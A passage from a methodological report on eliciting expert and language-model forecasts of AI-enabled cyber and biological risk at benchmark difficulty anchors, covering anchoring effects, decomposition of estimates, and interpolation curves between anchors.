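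That part of the condition may already have been true when the experts answered, and it was probably at least close. In 2025, leading AI models were far outscoring expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of this kind. A top team is a higher standard than a typical expert, so this does not prove that a model had met that standard by then.

Suppose that 0.3% was an overall forecast for 2028, and that one consistent person held both of the median views. If q is that person's probability that the whole condition would hold, and r is the risk if it did not, then

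0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can be at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. A person with these views considered the combination of abilities unlikely by 2028. If it turned out that AI already had all of them, the person could either raise the forecast to 1.5% immediately or conclude that the tests mean less than they had seemed to.

The second reaction is often reasonable. Someone who thinks a score is many years away will tend to picture an AI that is much better at everything and estimate the harm it could do. If a model reaches the score early because it happens to be good at that test, the estimate does not describe that model. The same could happen with the higher anchors in a cyber study. Organisers can limit the problem by testing the best current models on the anchor tasks just before the experts answer and sharing the results with them. They can also ask when each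 expert expects AI to reach each anchor, as Halstead and Righetti did, to see which experts are picturing an AI from the distant future.

### What changes when the result is real

In another project, forecasters saw an actual result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a randomised trial that Active Site ran in mid-2025 to measure how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The range of their biorisk forecasts also narrowed noticeably.

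This suggests that seeing real evidence resolves some of the disagreement that remains when experts answer hypothetical questions. However, the forecasters saw one another's estimates as well as the trial results, and people often move towards the group, so the trial results may not fully explain the change.

The same forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. Righetti's estimate of risk rises about sevenfold under a hypothetical trial result in which STEM graduates' success rate goes from 1% to 11%. The two studies define the harmful event differently, so these numbers don't conflict directly. In both, risk rises by a smaller factor than laboratory success, as one would expect if many people who gained the skill would never use it to do harm.

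Apart from that doubling, the multiples in these studies are similar. Risk rises six- or sevenfold in Righetti's report, three- to fivefold in the worm survey, and fivefold in both the biorisk study and most of the panel's catastrophe forecasts. Yet the conditions range from one trial result to an AI that equals the best humans at nearly everything. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the harms also differ. Or people who want to express "substantially more" may tend to multiply by about this much, whatever the condition. Giving a random half of one panel a mild condition and the other half an extreme one would help show whether a more extreme condition changes the answer.

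### Should experts simply be asked about the model?

Some critics would drop the anchors. They argue that once a model exists, experts should learn everything known about it and then directly estimate how much damage it will do in a year. A benchmark score is a poor summary of a model that experts can use themselves. A direct estimate can also include effects that a chain of separate factors leaves out. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, heavy losses push firms to spend more on security, the easiest targets run out, and governments may intervene. SaferAI's models omit these effects because they treat the risk factors as independent and hold defences constant.

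Analysts can decide whether to ask about an actual or a hypothetical model separately from whether to ask about total harm or its parts, but the argument combines the two choices. Halstead and Righetti asked about total harm from a hypothetical AI. An analyst could also ask how likely one step of an attack is to succeed with a named model.

The critics are persuasive about models that already exist. SaferAI's researchers accept that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach, and they are working to add evidence such as simulated networks, transcripts and incident records. But experts cannot be shown a model's results before it is built, and companies need to decide in advance which results should trigger stronger safeguards. Murray and colleagues map a whole range of scores to risk partly so that assessing a new model requires only its benchmark result. SaferAI's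 human panel took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario, so repeating it for every release would be slow. Reusing the old answers saves work only while they remain valid, though, and new defences or criminal methods could make them obsolete before AI reaches the top anchor.

Choosing between asking about total harm and asking about its parts is harder. SaferAI's researchers say that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. When a question is broad, each expert has to make their own assumptions about attackers, targets and defences, and two experts may give different totals because they pictured different events. In the pilot, experts interpreted even a question about a single step in several ways. Defenders also can't tell from a total alone which step to strengthen.

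Critics answer that agreement on the parts can be misleading. If experts agree about every factor but would disagree about the total, they disagree about how the factors combine, and the organisers have made that choice for them by choosing the formula. SaferAI's researchers reply that the experts could instead be picturing different scenarios. They also concede that averaging over different scenarios might be useful, and that they have not tested this.

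### Does splitting a judgment make it more accurate?

SaferAI's researchers cite studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996. A standard textbook on elicitation treats these studies as evidence that asking more detailed questions produces better estimates than asking only for the overall quantity. The researchers note that the studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs. Halstead and Righetti describe the research as more mixed. Splitting a judgment into parts has sometimes improved accuracy, but simple forecasting models generally match or beat complex ones, especially when data are sparse. Each extra factor also gives the analyst another choice that readers will struggle to check.

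SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that whatever they gain on the separate questions may be lost when they combine the answers. A small calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a direct estimate of damage is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and an analyst replaces it with four factors, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about

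1.5^√4 = 2.25

which beats the direct estimate. If the errors all go the same way, the product is wrong by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the direct estimate wins. With ten factors, as in SaferAI's ransomware model, each would have to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.4 just to match the direct estimate, even with independent errors. An expert who overrates AI in general will probably overrate it on most of the factors, so independence is optimistic.

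Halstead and Righetti used both methods in the worm survey, which allows a rough comparison. Their decomposed model, which multiplied attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage, implied that the hypothetical AI result would add about $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. The direct question about the chance of a $10 billion attack leads to similar figures. Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline answers into expected damage of $2.4 billion a year for experts and $990 million for superforecasters. Multiplying these by the reported factors of 3.5 and 3 adds roughly $6 billion and $2 billion a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they supplied the damage figures for both calculations.

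The other direct question, about total damage from all worms, gave increases of $52 billion and $23 billion. Halstead and Righetti considered even the baseline answers implausible, because they were about ten times what the historical record implies. The likely cause is how people handle very small probabilities. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026, and that alone adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion to expected damage. The answers to the two direct questions, from much the same people, differed from each other far more than one of them differed from the decomposed model's result. Asking directly therefore doesn't produce a single answer against which to judge the model's parts.

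Splitting the risk also showed that experts, superforecasters and the authors disagreed substantially about which attackers it would come from, even though they broadly agreed on its size. They disagreed particularly about how willing states are to launch worms and how capable the middle tier of attackers is. Two groups that reach the same total for different reasons may react very differently to news about one kind of attacker.

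SaferAI's researchers would like to use both approaches in future, checking the detailed models against broad estimates. For an existing model, organisers could randomly assign half the experts to estimate total damage directly and the other half to estimate the factors at the anchor matching the model's score. A large gap between the two results would suggest a missing reaction, a badly chosen anchor or a misread question, and the experts' written reasons might show which. This check couldn't cover the many anchors above the best current model's score.

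## How do the order and spacing of the anchors change what experts say?

An expert's answers at five anchors depend on one another, because the expert compares each answer with the ones before it, whether the tasks appear one at a time or all at once. In SaferAI's pilot, the tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants told Murray and colleagues afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time.

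The final estimates are consistent with this. The five experts who answered throughout each took four steps from one anchor to the next. Of these 20 steps, their estimates rose at 17, stayed the same at one and fell at two. But experts who believed that more capable AI does more harm would also give rising estimates, so this count can't show how strong the pull was. The written reasons are more informative. In their reasons for the last task, all three members of group A compared it with the one before. One wrote that it was harder, so "I'll grade it a bit higher than the previous one".

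Comparing neighbouring tasks helps experts judge the differences between their estimates, but not the overall level. If the first estimate is ten points too high, the later ones can be too high as well and still look orderly. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports a similar effect with prices. Students treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay it for various products, and then stated the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost everyone valued the keyboard above a trackball. Cyber experts' estimates should be less arbitrary, because they know more about attacks than these students knew about keyboard prices, but a neatly rising set of estimates is still poor evidence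 that the level is right.

### When is a lower answer for a harder task a mistake?

Experts' estimates fell twice in the pilot, both times at Unbreakable (FST 123 minutes), which followed Network Tools (FST 42 minutes). One expert went from 45% to 40%, and another from 35% to 32%. The first explained that Unbreakable was more tedious and required less creativity, so an AI that could solve Network Tools might be more useful for making malware.

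Such a fall is inconsistent if the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can. Let U(a) be the set of ways an attacker could use an AI at anchor a, and let b be a harder anchor. If the AI at b also solves every easier task, then U(a) is contained in U(b). An attacker who picks the best available use succeeds with probability

p(b) = max over U(b) ≥ max over U(a) = p(a)

because adding options can't make the best one worse. In the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues told the simulated experts that the AI could complete every task up to and including the one described, so their estimates should never have fallen.

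The pilot's question was less explicit. It told experts to assume that a given task was the hardest the AI could solve, but didn't add that the AI could solve the tasks they had already seen. An expert who thought Unbreakable was easier than Network Tools could infer that this AI would fail at Network Tools. On that reading, giving 40% for Unbreakable after 45% for Network Tools is consistent. The organisers would have learned from the lower number that the expert disputed the ranking of the tasks, which they would have missed if they had required estimates to rise.

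A lower answer can also be right when the question asks for an average over attackers and the mix of attackers changes. Suppose ten criminal groups succeed 60% of the time. A stronger AI raises their success rate to 65% but also attracts ten weaker groups, who succeed 40% of the time. The average falls to 52.5% even though the AI helps every group. SaferAI's scenarios limit this effect by fixing the general type of attacker, but they let the number of groups grow. The organisers could rule the effect out by asking about the same groups at every anchor.

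One expert on the human ransomware panel gave the same number at all five anchors for one risk factor. This broke the usual pattern but not the rule, because the estimates never fell. The expert may have been tired, or the answer may have been sincere. In the panel's discussion of how many groups would join in, someone pointed out that the hardest barrier to becoming a partner in a ransomware operation isn't technical, and that one operation had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. An AI that solves harder puzzles wouldn't remove that kind of barrier.

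The other expert's estimate, a third of the stated baseline, is harder to defend. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. The expert may instead have misread the question about ransoms, like most of the simulated experts in Lorenz and Fritz's study, who started from a figure a little under a third of the one intended. This is a guess, because Murray and colleagues don't name the risk factor.

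### Why did the simulated experts' answers go up and down?

In the ransomware attack on a smaller firm, for example, the simulated experts' most likely value for the chance that a victim pays fell from 33.7% with the best AI of late 2025 to 29.8% at the top anchors. Murray and colleagues calculated both values from 100,000 random draws, so some movement is noise. Four steps of the attack with estimated success rates below 100% were tied to neither benchmark, so their values should have been identical at both levels. Their most likely values differed between the levels by at most 0.6 percentage points, about a sixth of the 3.9-point fall in the chance of payment.

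The change in the most likely value is weak evidence that the simulated experts expected fewer victims to pay. The 5th percentile barely moved, from 12.3% to 12.2%, as did the 95th, from 62.8% to 62.1%. The most likely value is the peak of a distribution that combines five experts' answers, and small changes can make that peak jump from one expert's preferred value to another's.

Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have responded to each task's relevance as well as its difficulty. Some human experts also considered relevance. Krys, a co-author of the study, reports that some said a benchmark task was not really relevant to the step they had to estimate. When the panel considered whether victims pay, it discussed whether a good coder is also a good negotiator. Some members argued that the abilities of earlier AI models had tended to improve together, but that this was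 less true with newer training methods, so an AI could become very strong at technical subjects without writing much better.

That argument justifies a flat line but doesn't explain a fall. Under the question's terms, an AI that solves an irrelevant hard task still solves the relevant easier ones. The same problem applies to the suggestion that the language model's judgement of difficulty was more accurate than SaferAI's ranking. If the task ranked 35th is really easier than the one ranked 34th, an AI at the 35th can still solve both. Either explanation can account for a fall only if the simulated expert judged the specific task it was shown and partly disregarded the rest of the description.

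Random error is another possible cause, and closer spacing makes it easier to see. SaferAI ran the language model at a setting that deliberately varies its answers, and gave it ten anchors per benchmark, compared with five for the human experts. Suppose the true probability rises in equal steps by a total of 20 points from the easiest anchor to the hardest, and each panel average has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points.

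| | Five anchors | Ten anchors |
|---|---|---|
| True rise per step | 5 points | 2.2 points |
| Chance that a step appears to fall | 12% | 30% |
| Expected number of falls | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Doubling the number of anchors therefore produces more than five times as many falls, even though no one's beliefs change. Some of SaferAI's anchors were closer together than this. Shuffled AES and EzMaze are 34th and 35th on the Cybench list. If solving one more task makes almost no difference to an attacker, the estimate for EzMaze has nearly an even chance of being lower than the one for Shuffled AES.

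SaferAI could learn which explanation is right by looking at where the dips occur. If the ranking is wrong, the same task should cause a dip in most of the risk factors tied to its benchmark. If relevance is the cause, the dips should come at different tasks for different factors. If random error is the cause, the dips should move when SaferAI runs the same questions again. Analysts should look for these patterns before fitting a curve that smooths the dips away.

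### Tasks seen together or one at a time

Seeing all the task descriptions at once may have encouraged the human ransomware panel to give steadily rising answers.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
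|---|---|---|
| People who saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number had little influence until they could compare it with another, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Similarly, an FST of 244 minutes means little to an expert until they see that other tasks took 42 or 330 minutes. But an expert can judge from a task's subject how relevant it is to an attack, without seeing any other task. Hsee's result therefore suggests that difficulty should have more influence when experts see all the tasks together, and relevance should have more when they see them one at a time.

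This fits the difference between the human panel and SaferAI's simulated experts, who seem to have received a separate prompt for each anchor. Lorenz and Fritz instead let each simulated expert keep the conversation from earlier tasks, including its own estimates, to match the conditions of the human studies. Both simulated panels then gave estimates that rose steadily across the pilot's five tasks, even at Unbreakable, where they averaged 51% and 61%. The human groups, who had doubted that Unbreakable was as hard as its FST implied, averaged 30% and 39%.

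The comparison is suggestive, but Lorenz and Fritz also used different language models, fewer anchors and a second round, any of which could have made the answers smoother. They describe a trade-off between keeping the history, which makes related estimates more coherent, and resetting it, which makes each estimate more independent of the last.

Hsee's dictionaries have no correct price, so neither showing them together nor showing them separately is clearly better. Estimates of harm are different, because the question implies that they shouldn't fall as the tasks get harder. Showing all the tasks together may help experts apply this rule. But if the display leads experts to give rising estimates, the rise is weaker evidence of how strongly they believe that a harder task means more danger.

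### Starting from 25%

The pilot's 25% baseline may have caused anchoring bias. In the classic experiment on this effect, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% of the difference.

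Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents inspect a house and gave them information packs that differed in the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The difference between the average valuations was 41% of the difference between the asking prices.

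The pilot's experts clearly started from the 25% baseline. At the easiest task, all seven who gave a usable answer finished between 25.5% and 30%, and one first estimate at the next task was 25.1%, which makes sense only as 25% plus a little. But unlike the number on the wheel, the baseline was evidence, because it came from professional forecasters. An expert who thinks a weak AI adds almost nothing should answer close to 25%.

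The influence of the baseline is harder to judge at the difficult anchors. The average estimate for the hardest task was 58.2%. If the forecasters had put the baseline at 35% instead, an expert who thought the AI would add about 33 points would say 68%, and one who thought it would multiply success by 2.3 would say 81%. An expert who thought such an AI would make the group's own skill irrelevant would still say 58%. All three views are reasonable. Showing different experts different baselines would therefore measure how much the baseline changes their estimates, but not how much of that change is a mistake.

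In their methodology, Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would accept a wrong baseline. They sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person whose job was to look for errors. An expert who spots an implausible number could still be drawn a few points towards a plausible one. In the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that giving reviewers a finished baseline model may pull their judgments towards it. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then agree on one, which would cost more.

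Experts can also supply the baseline themselves. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the baseline risk of an epidemic was the experts' own median forecast. This removes the organisers' influence on the starting number. But experts may still stay too close to their own number, and their forecasts are harder to compare when they start from different baselines.

Anchoring bias may counteract the urge to raise each answer that the pilot's participants reported. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence began 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students started from the first few steps and adjusted too little. Experts who begin with the easiest anchor may likewise stay too close to their low early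 estimates, which would make the later ones too low. It is therefore uncertain whether the order raises or lowers estimates overall, and the upward pull that participants felt is not enough reason to correct the pilot's estimates downwards.

### How the other tasks on the list affect an answer

The choice of the remaining anchors may also matter. Parducci studied how people rate things on scales such as "small" to "large", and found that a rating depends on what else is in the set. In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), for example, he described students who judged the same misdeeds more leniently when the rest of the list was nastier. His range-frequency model, from 1965, combines an item's distance from the two extremes with its rank. With equal weights, which often fit reasonably well, an item's position between the lowest and highest ratings is

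½ × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + ½ × (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

where s is the item's value and n is the number of items.

Suppose experts always give the easiest anchor 27.0% and the hardest 58.2%, the pilot's averages, and place the others by Parducci's formula. The table shows how their estimate of harm for the same 123-minute task would change across three sets of anchors. The first set is the pilot's, the second includes an invented 20-minute task, and the third ends with the longest FST in Cybench.

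| FSTs of the five anchors (minutes) | Position by distance | Position by rank | Estimate at 123 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 42, 123, 244, 330 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 40.4% |
| 7, 20, 42, 123, 330 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 44.3% |
| 7, 42, 123, 244, 1,494 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 36.0% |

The estimate varies by 8 points across the rows, even though the AI in the question is the same in each. An extra easy task moves the 123-minute task up the ranking and raises its estimate, while a much harder top task makes the 123-minute task look easy and lowers its estimate.

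This result depends heavily on the assumption that the hardest anchor always gets 58.2%. Poulton's *Bias in Quantifying Judgments* (1989) gives a reason to consider that assumption. He reviewed experiments in which people judged physical quantities such as loudness, and concluded that they tend to spread their answers over much the same span whether the range of stimuli is wide or narrow. If experts on harm did this, a study whose anchors stopped at moderately hard tasks would produce almost as large a rise in estimated probability as one that covered the whole benchmark. This tendency could also contribute to the difference in slope between Cybench and BountyBench.

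These effects should be weaker for probabilities than for ratings. The meaning of a word like "large" depends on what is being compared, so a rating that changes with the set isn't necessarily wrong. But a 40% chance of success means 40 successes in 100 attempts, whatever else is on the list. The pilot also provides some evidence against a span common to all experts. Although both groups saw the same tasks, the three members of group A raised their estimates by 42, 42 and 47 points from the easiest anchor to the hardest, while the two in group B each raised theirs by 12.5. Each expert might still have a personal span that would stay the same with different tasks, but the pilot couldn't test this.

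Research on how people divide up probabilities is less directly applicable. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. People who saw a full list of causes gave "all other problems" 7.8%. Another group saw the list with three causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14.0%. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest that such results occur because people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. They found the bias in five studies. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading specialists in decision analysis were also susceptible.

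The categories in those studies exclude one another, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. Anchors are separate suppositions, so experts have no fixed total to divide among them, and an expert who thinks AI makes no difference can answer 25% at all five. The nearest equivalent would be to divide the whole rise equally among the steps between anchors. The pilot's averages didn't follow that pattern, changing by 9.0, −0.6, 12.8 and 10.0 points after the easiest anchor.

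The bias would apply directly if organisers asked where a sudden jump in risk is most likely and listed the gaps between anchors as the options. Splitting one gap into three would probably raise the total probability experts assign to it. The bias also applies when experts assign probabilities to bands of damage, and may be one reason the worm survey's respondents gave so much weight to damage in the trillions of dollars.

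### Tests that would separate belief from method

No published elicitation at benchmark anchors appears to have varied the order or the set of anchors to measure how either affects experts' answers. A study could vary either one without changing the question.

Presenting the anchors in random order would address several problems. Each expert would give their first answer before seeing any other task, so the first answers together would show what experts say about each task in isolation. The organisers could compare these with answers from experts who saw the same task later. If experts who had just seen a harder task gave higher estimates for Unbreakable, for example, anchoring bias would be a likely cause. The organisers would have to collect all the private estimates before any discussion, since group members can't easily discuss tasks they haven't yet seen.

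Giving experts different sets of anchors would test the effects of range and spacing. Half might see tasks with FSTs of 7, 11, 42, 45 and 123 minutes, and the other half tasks with FSTs of 123 and 244 minutes and three harder ones. Both groups would estimate harm for an AI that can solve the 123-minute task. If the estimates depended only on the experts' beliefs, the two groups' averages would be about the same. Parducci's model implies that the first group would give a higher estimate, because the 123-minute task is the hardest in its set and the easiest in the second group's.

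Human panels are too small for either comparison. SaferAI's larger panel had nine people in total. Based on the spread among the pilot's five experts, a study would need about 29 experts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the 123-minute anchor. It would need more than 200 per group at the hardest anchor, where opinions varied far more.

Repeating an anchor needs fewer people, because each expert serves as their own comparison. The organisers could ask about Network Tools early on and again at the end. Random differences between the two answers would show how precisely experts can answer, and a consistent rise would suggest that the tasks in between had changed how they used the scale. Experts might remember their first number and repeat it, so leaving a few days between the two questions would help. Using a different task of similar difficulty and subject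 the second time would hide the repetition better, but any difference between the tasks would affect the result.

All these tests are cheap with simulated experts. Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware elicitation costs about $11 a run, so running it in twenty random orders would cost roughly $220. Another twenty runs could reset the conversation before every question. The results might not hold for people, but they would show whether the ups and downs in SaferAI's simulated estimates come from asking about each anchor separately. Eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios rely on those estimates alone.

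## Which curve should fill the gaps between anchors?

The average estimates in SaferAI's pilot were 27.0%, 36.0%, 35.4%, 48.2% and 58.2%, for AI models whose hardest solvable tasks have first solve times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. Suppose a new model can solve tasks of up to 180 minutes. The experts weren't asked about 180 minutes, so the estimate for this model depends on which rule the analyst chooses. Common rules give estimates from 35% to 47%. For a model that can solve Cybench's hardest task, which took the fastest team almost 25 hours, these rules give estimates from about 54% to an impossible 194%.

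### Steps and straight lines

The simplest rule is a step function, the rounding down that SaferAI used. If a and b are neighbouring anchors, every model from a up to b gets the estimate for a:

p(s) = p(a) for a ≤ s < b

At 180 minutes this rule gives 35.4%, which is the experts' average at 123 minutes. The rule uses only the order of the tasks, so the estimate is the same whether the analyst measures difficulty in minutes or by rank.

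Rounding to the nearest anchor instead makes the estimate depend on the scale of the capability axis. On a linear scale in minutes, 180 is closer to 123 than to 244, so the estimate is 35.4%. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, 180 is closer to 244, because 244 is 1.36 times 180 while 180 is 1.46 times 123. The estimate is then 48.2%.

Straight lines between neighbouring anchors are less sensitive. In minutes, they produce the same averages as spreading weight over two anchor states, and the estimate at 180 is 41.4%. On a log scale the formula becomes

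p(s) = p(a) + [ln(s/a) / ln(b/a)] × [p(b) − p(a)]

which gives 42.5%. Lines pass through every average the experts gave and are easy to check by hand. They also reproduce the slight fall from 36.0% to 35.4% between 42 and 123 minutes, which an analyst may want to remove first.

### Repairing the dip

Isotonic regression is the standard way to do so. It finds the values q₁ to q₅ that never fall and are as close as possible to the experts' averages p₁ to p₅, by minimising

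Σ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)², subject to q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ q₃ ≤ q₄ ≤ q₅

where wᵢ is the weight of each anchor. In practice, the analyst looks for neighbours in the wrong order, replaces both with their weighted average, and repeats until none are left. With equal weights, 36.0% and 35.4% both become 35.7%. The other three averages stay as they were.

The result depends on whether the analyst pools before or after averaging the experts. In the pilot, only two of the five experts gave a lower estimate at 123 minutes than at 42. Pooling each one's answers before averaging replaces 45% and 40% with 42.5% for one, and 35% and 32% with 33.5% for the other. The average across all five experts then rises from 35.2% at 42 minutes to 36.2% at 123, because two of the others had raised their estimates. Pooling before averaging seems better when the individual answers are available, since it doesn't change consistent experts'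 answers.

The choice hardly matters for the pilot's averages, because the fall of 0.6 percentage points is less than half its standard error of about 1.5 points. A larger fall, or one that an expert has explained, is a reason to ask again. The expert who went from 45% to 40% had a reason, and pooling replaces both answers with 42.5%, which the expert never gave. The organisers could instead ask whether the expert is picturing an AI that can still solve the earlier task, and let them revise either answer. If several experts think the tasks are in the wrong order, changing the order is better than averaging the answers.

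Isotonic regression supplies values only at the anchors, so the analyst still needs a rule for the gaps.

### Smooth curves that never fall

Straight lines have corners at the anchors, so an analyst may prefer a smooth curve. An ordinary cubic spline, which joins cubic curves so that their slopes and curvatures match where they meet, can add bumps between the anchors. One common version, the natural spline, rises to about 38% at 68 minutes when fitted through the pilot's five averages and then falls to 35.4% at 123 minutes, although no expert suggested a peak at 68 minutes.

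Fritsch and Carlson, in *Monotone Piecewise Cubic Interpolation* (1980), showed how to prevent this. Between anchors a and b, let h = b − a and t = (s − a)/h, and let mₐ and m_b be the curve's slopes at the two ends. The cubic is

p(s) = p(a)(1 − 3t² + 2t³) + p(b)(3t² − 2t³) + h mₐ(t − 2t² + t³) + h m_b(t³ − t²)

The curve can't switch between rising and falling between a and b if its slopes at both points are between zero and three times the slope of the straight line from a to b. If that line is flat, both slopes have to be zero.

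Pooling the dip to 35.7% makes the curve flat from 42 to 123 minutes, with a slope of zero at 123. The curve then rises more slowly at first than a straight line would, reaching about 40% at 180 minutes, or 41% on a log scale. This difference comes from requiring the curve to be smooth, not from the experts' answers. Some members of the human ransomware panel expected sudden jumps, which a smooth curve represents no better than a straight line does.

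### Fitting a logistic curve

A two-parameter logistic curve, whose log-odds form a straight line, describes the whole range with one formula. Fitting that line to the log-odds of the five averages by least squares, with every anchor counting equally, gives

in minutes: ln[p/(1 − p)] = −0.930 + 0.00367 s

in log minutes: ln[p/(1 − p)] = −1.665 + 0.294 ln s

The table compares the estimates at 180 minutes.

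| Rule | Scale in minutes | Scale in log minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Step function | 35% | 35% |
| Straight lines | 41% | 43% |
| Monotone cubic, after pooling the dip | 40% | 41% |
| Two-parameter logistic | 43% | 47% |

Unlike the other rules, the logistic curves don't pass through the experts' averages. The curve in minutes is off by at most 4.5 percentage points, at the 42-minute anchor. The curve in log minutes gives 43.8% at 123 minutes, where the experts averaged 35.4%, and 51.0% at 330 minutes, where they averaged 58.2%.

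Whether this is a fault depends on why the answers were uneven. If the average at 123 minutes is low by chance, a curve that smooths it away may be closer to what a larger panel would have said. But if the experts were right that the task's FST overstates its difficulty, smoothing discards a correct judgment. It would then be better to move the anchor to a shorter time and fit the curve again.

### Beyond the hardest anchor

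The choice of rule matters much more above 330 minutes. Cybench's hardest task has an FST of 1,494 minutes. Extending the last straight line that far gives a probability of 194% if the line is drawn in minutes and 108% if it is drawn in log minutes. The line drawn in minutes passes 100% at about 690 minutes.

Logistic curves can't exceed 100%, but their estimates depend on whether solving time is measured in minutes or log minutes. At 1,494 minutes, the curve in minutes gives 99% and the one in log minutes gives 62%. The odds of success rise by about 25% for each extra hour of solving time on the first curve, and by about 23% each time the solving time doubles on the second. Going from 330 to 1,494 minutes adds more than 19 hours but only about 2.2 doublings, so the odds grow 72-fold on the first curve and 1.6-fold on the second.

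Fitting the pilot's two discussion groups separately shows how far the axis can override the experts' own views.

| Answers used | At 1,494 minutes, scale in minutes | At 1,494 minutes, scale in log minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 99% | 62% |
| Group A | 99.9% | 75% |
| Group B | 80% | 39% |

Group B raised its estimates only from 25.5% to 38% across all the anchors, but a curve in minutes gives an estimate of 80% for that group. Switching axes changes group B's result by 41 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two groups on either axis.

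Using task rank gives yet another answer, because the 24-hour task is only a few places above the top anchor. A logistic curve fitted to the anchors' places on SaferAI's list gives about 54% for the 24-hour task, which is less than the experts' average at the top anchor.

A log scale treats the step from 10 to 20 minutes as equal to the step from 10 to 20 hours, which seems closer to how people think about difficulty than treating every extra minute alike. A linear scale in minutes fits the pilot's averages better, but with only five experts, a better fit within the observed range is weak evidence about a task more than four times as long.

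Analysts should therefore choose the axis before they see the answers, and report results on at least one other axis. The choice is unimportant if the estimates agree, as they nearly do for straight lines at 180 minutes. If they differ as much as they do at 1,494 minutes, the estimate depends on the axis as well as the answers.

### A floor and a ceiling

A two-parameter logistic curve also ignores the baseline 25% chance of success without AI, because its formula runs from 0% to 100%. On the log scale, the fitted curve gives 19% for a model that can solve only Cybench's easiest task (2 minutes), which would mean that a weak AI makes criminals less successful. On the scale in minutes, the curve gives 28% at zero, so an AI that can't solve any task seems to help them.

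Adding a floor L and a ceiling U gives a four-parameter curve:

p(s) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^−(α + βs))

The floor, L, is the baseline, and the ceiling, U, would be the experts' estimate for the best AI they can imagine. That estimate may well be below 100%, because some obstacles don't depend on the attacker's technical ability. Once L and U are fixed, the analyst fits a straight line to ln[(p − L)/(U − p)] instead of the ordinary log-odds. Experts in the pilot weren't asked for a ceiling, so the 80% in the table is invented.

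| Floor and ceiling | 180 minutes, scale in minutes | 180 minutes, scale in log minutes | 1,494 minutes, scale in minutes | 1,494 minutes, scale in log minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 43% | 47% | 99% | 62% |
| 25% and 100% | 40% | 45% | 100% | 75% |
| 25% and 80% | 41% | 46% | 80% | 68% |

Changing the ceiling barely affects the estimate at 180 minutes but greatly affects it at 1,494 minutes, where a ceiling of 80% shrinks the gap between the two axes' estimates from 37 points to 12. Asking one extra question about the ceiling would therefore improve the upper end of the curve more than refining the fit.

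The floor works better on the log scale, where the curve falls to exactly 25% at zero minutes because zero is infinitely far to the left. On a linear scale of minutes, the curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100% still gives 29% at zero.

Fixing a floor also makes the fit more sensitive to answers close to it. If the average at the easiest anchor had been 26% instead of 27%, the estimate for the 24-hour task, on the log scale with a ceiling of 100%, would have been 81% instead of 75%. The effect is this large because 26% is only half as far above the floor as 27%, and log-odds magnify the difference. An average below the floor would have no log-odds. Minimising the errors in percentage points rather than in log-odds avoids both problems.

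The experts' answers at five anchors are barely enough to estimate all four parameters. On the scale in minutes, with the floor at 25%, curves with ceilings of 60%, 80% and 100% each have a largest miss of just under 6 percentage points at the anchors. The curves with ceilings of 80% and 100% differ by at most 1.3 percentage points at the anchors, but by 20 at the 24-hour task. The answers stop well before the curve levels off, so they contain almost no information about the ceiling.

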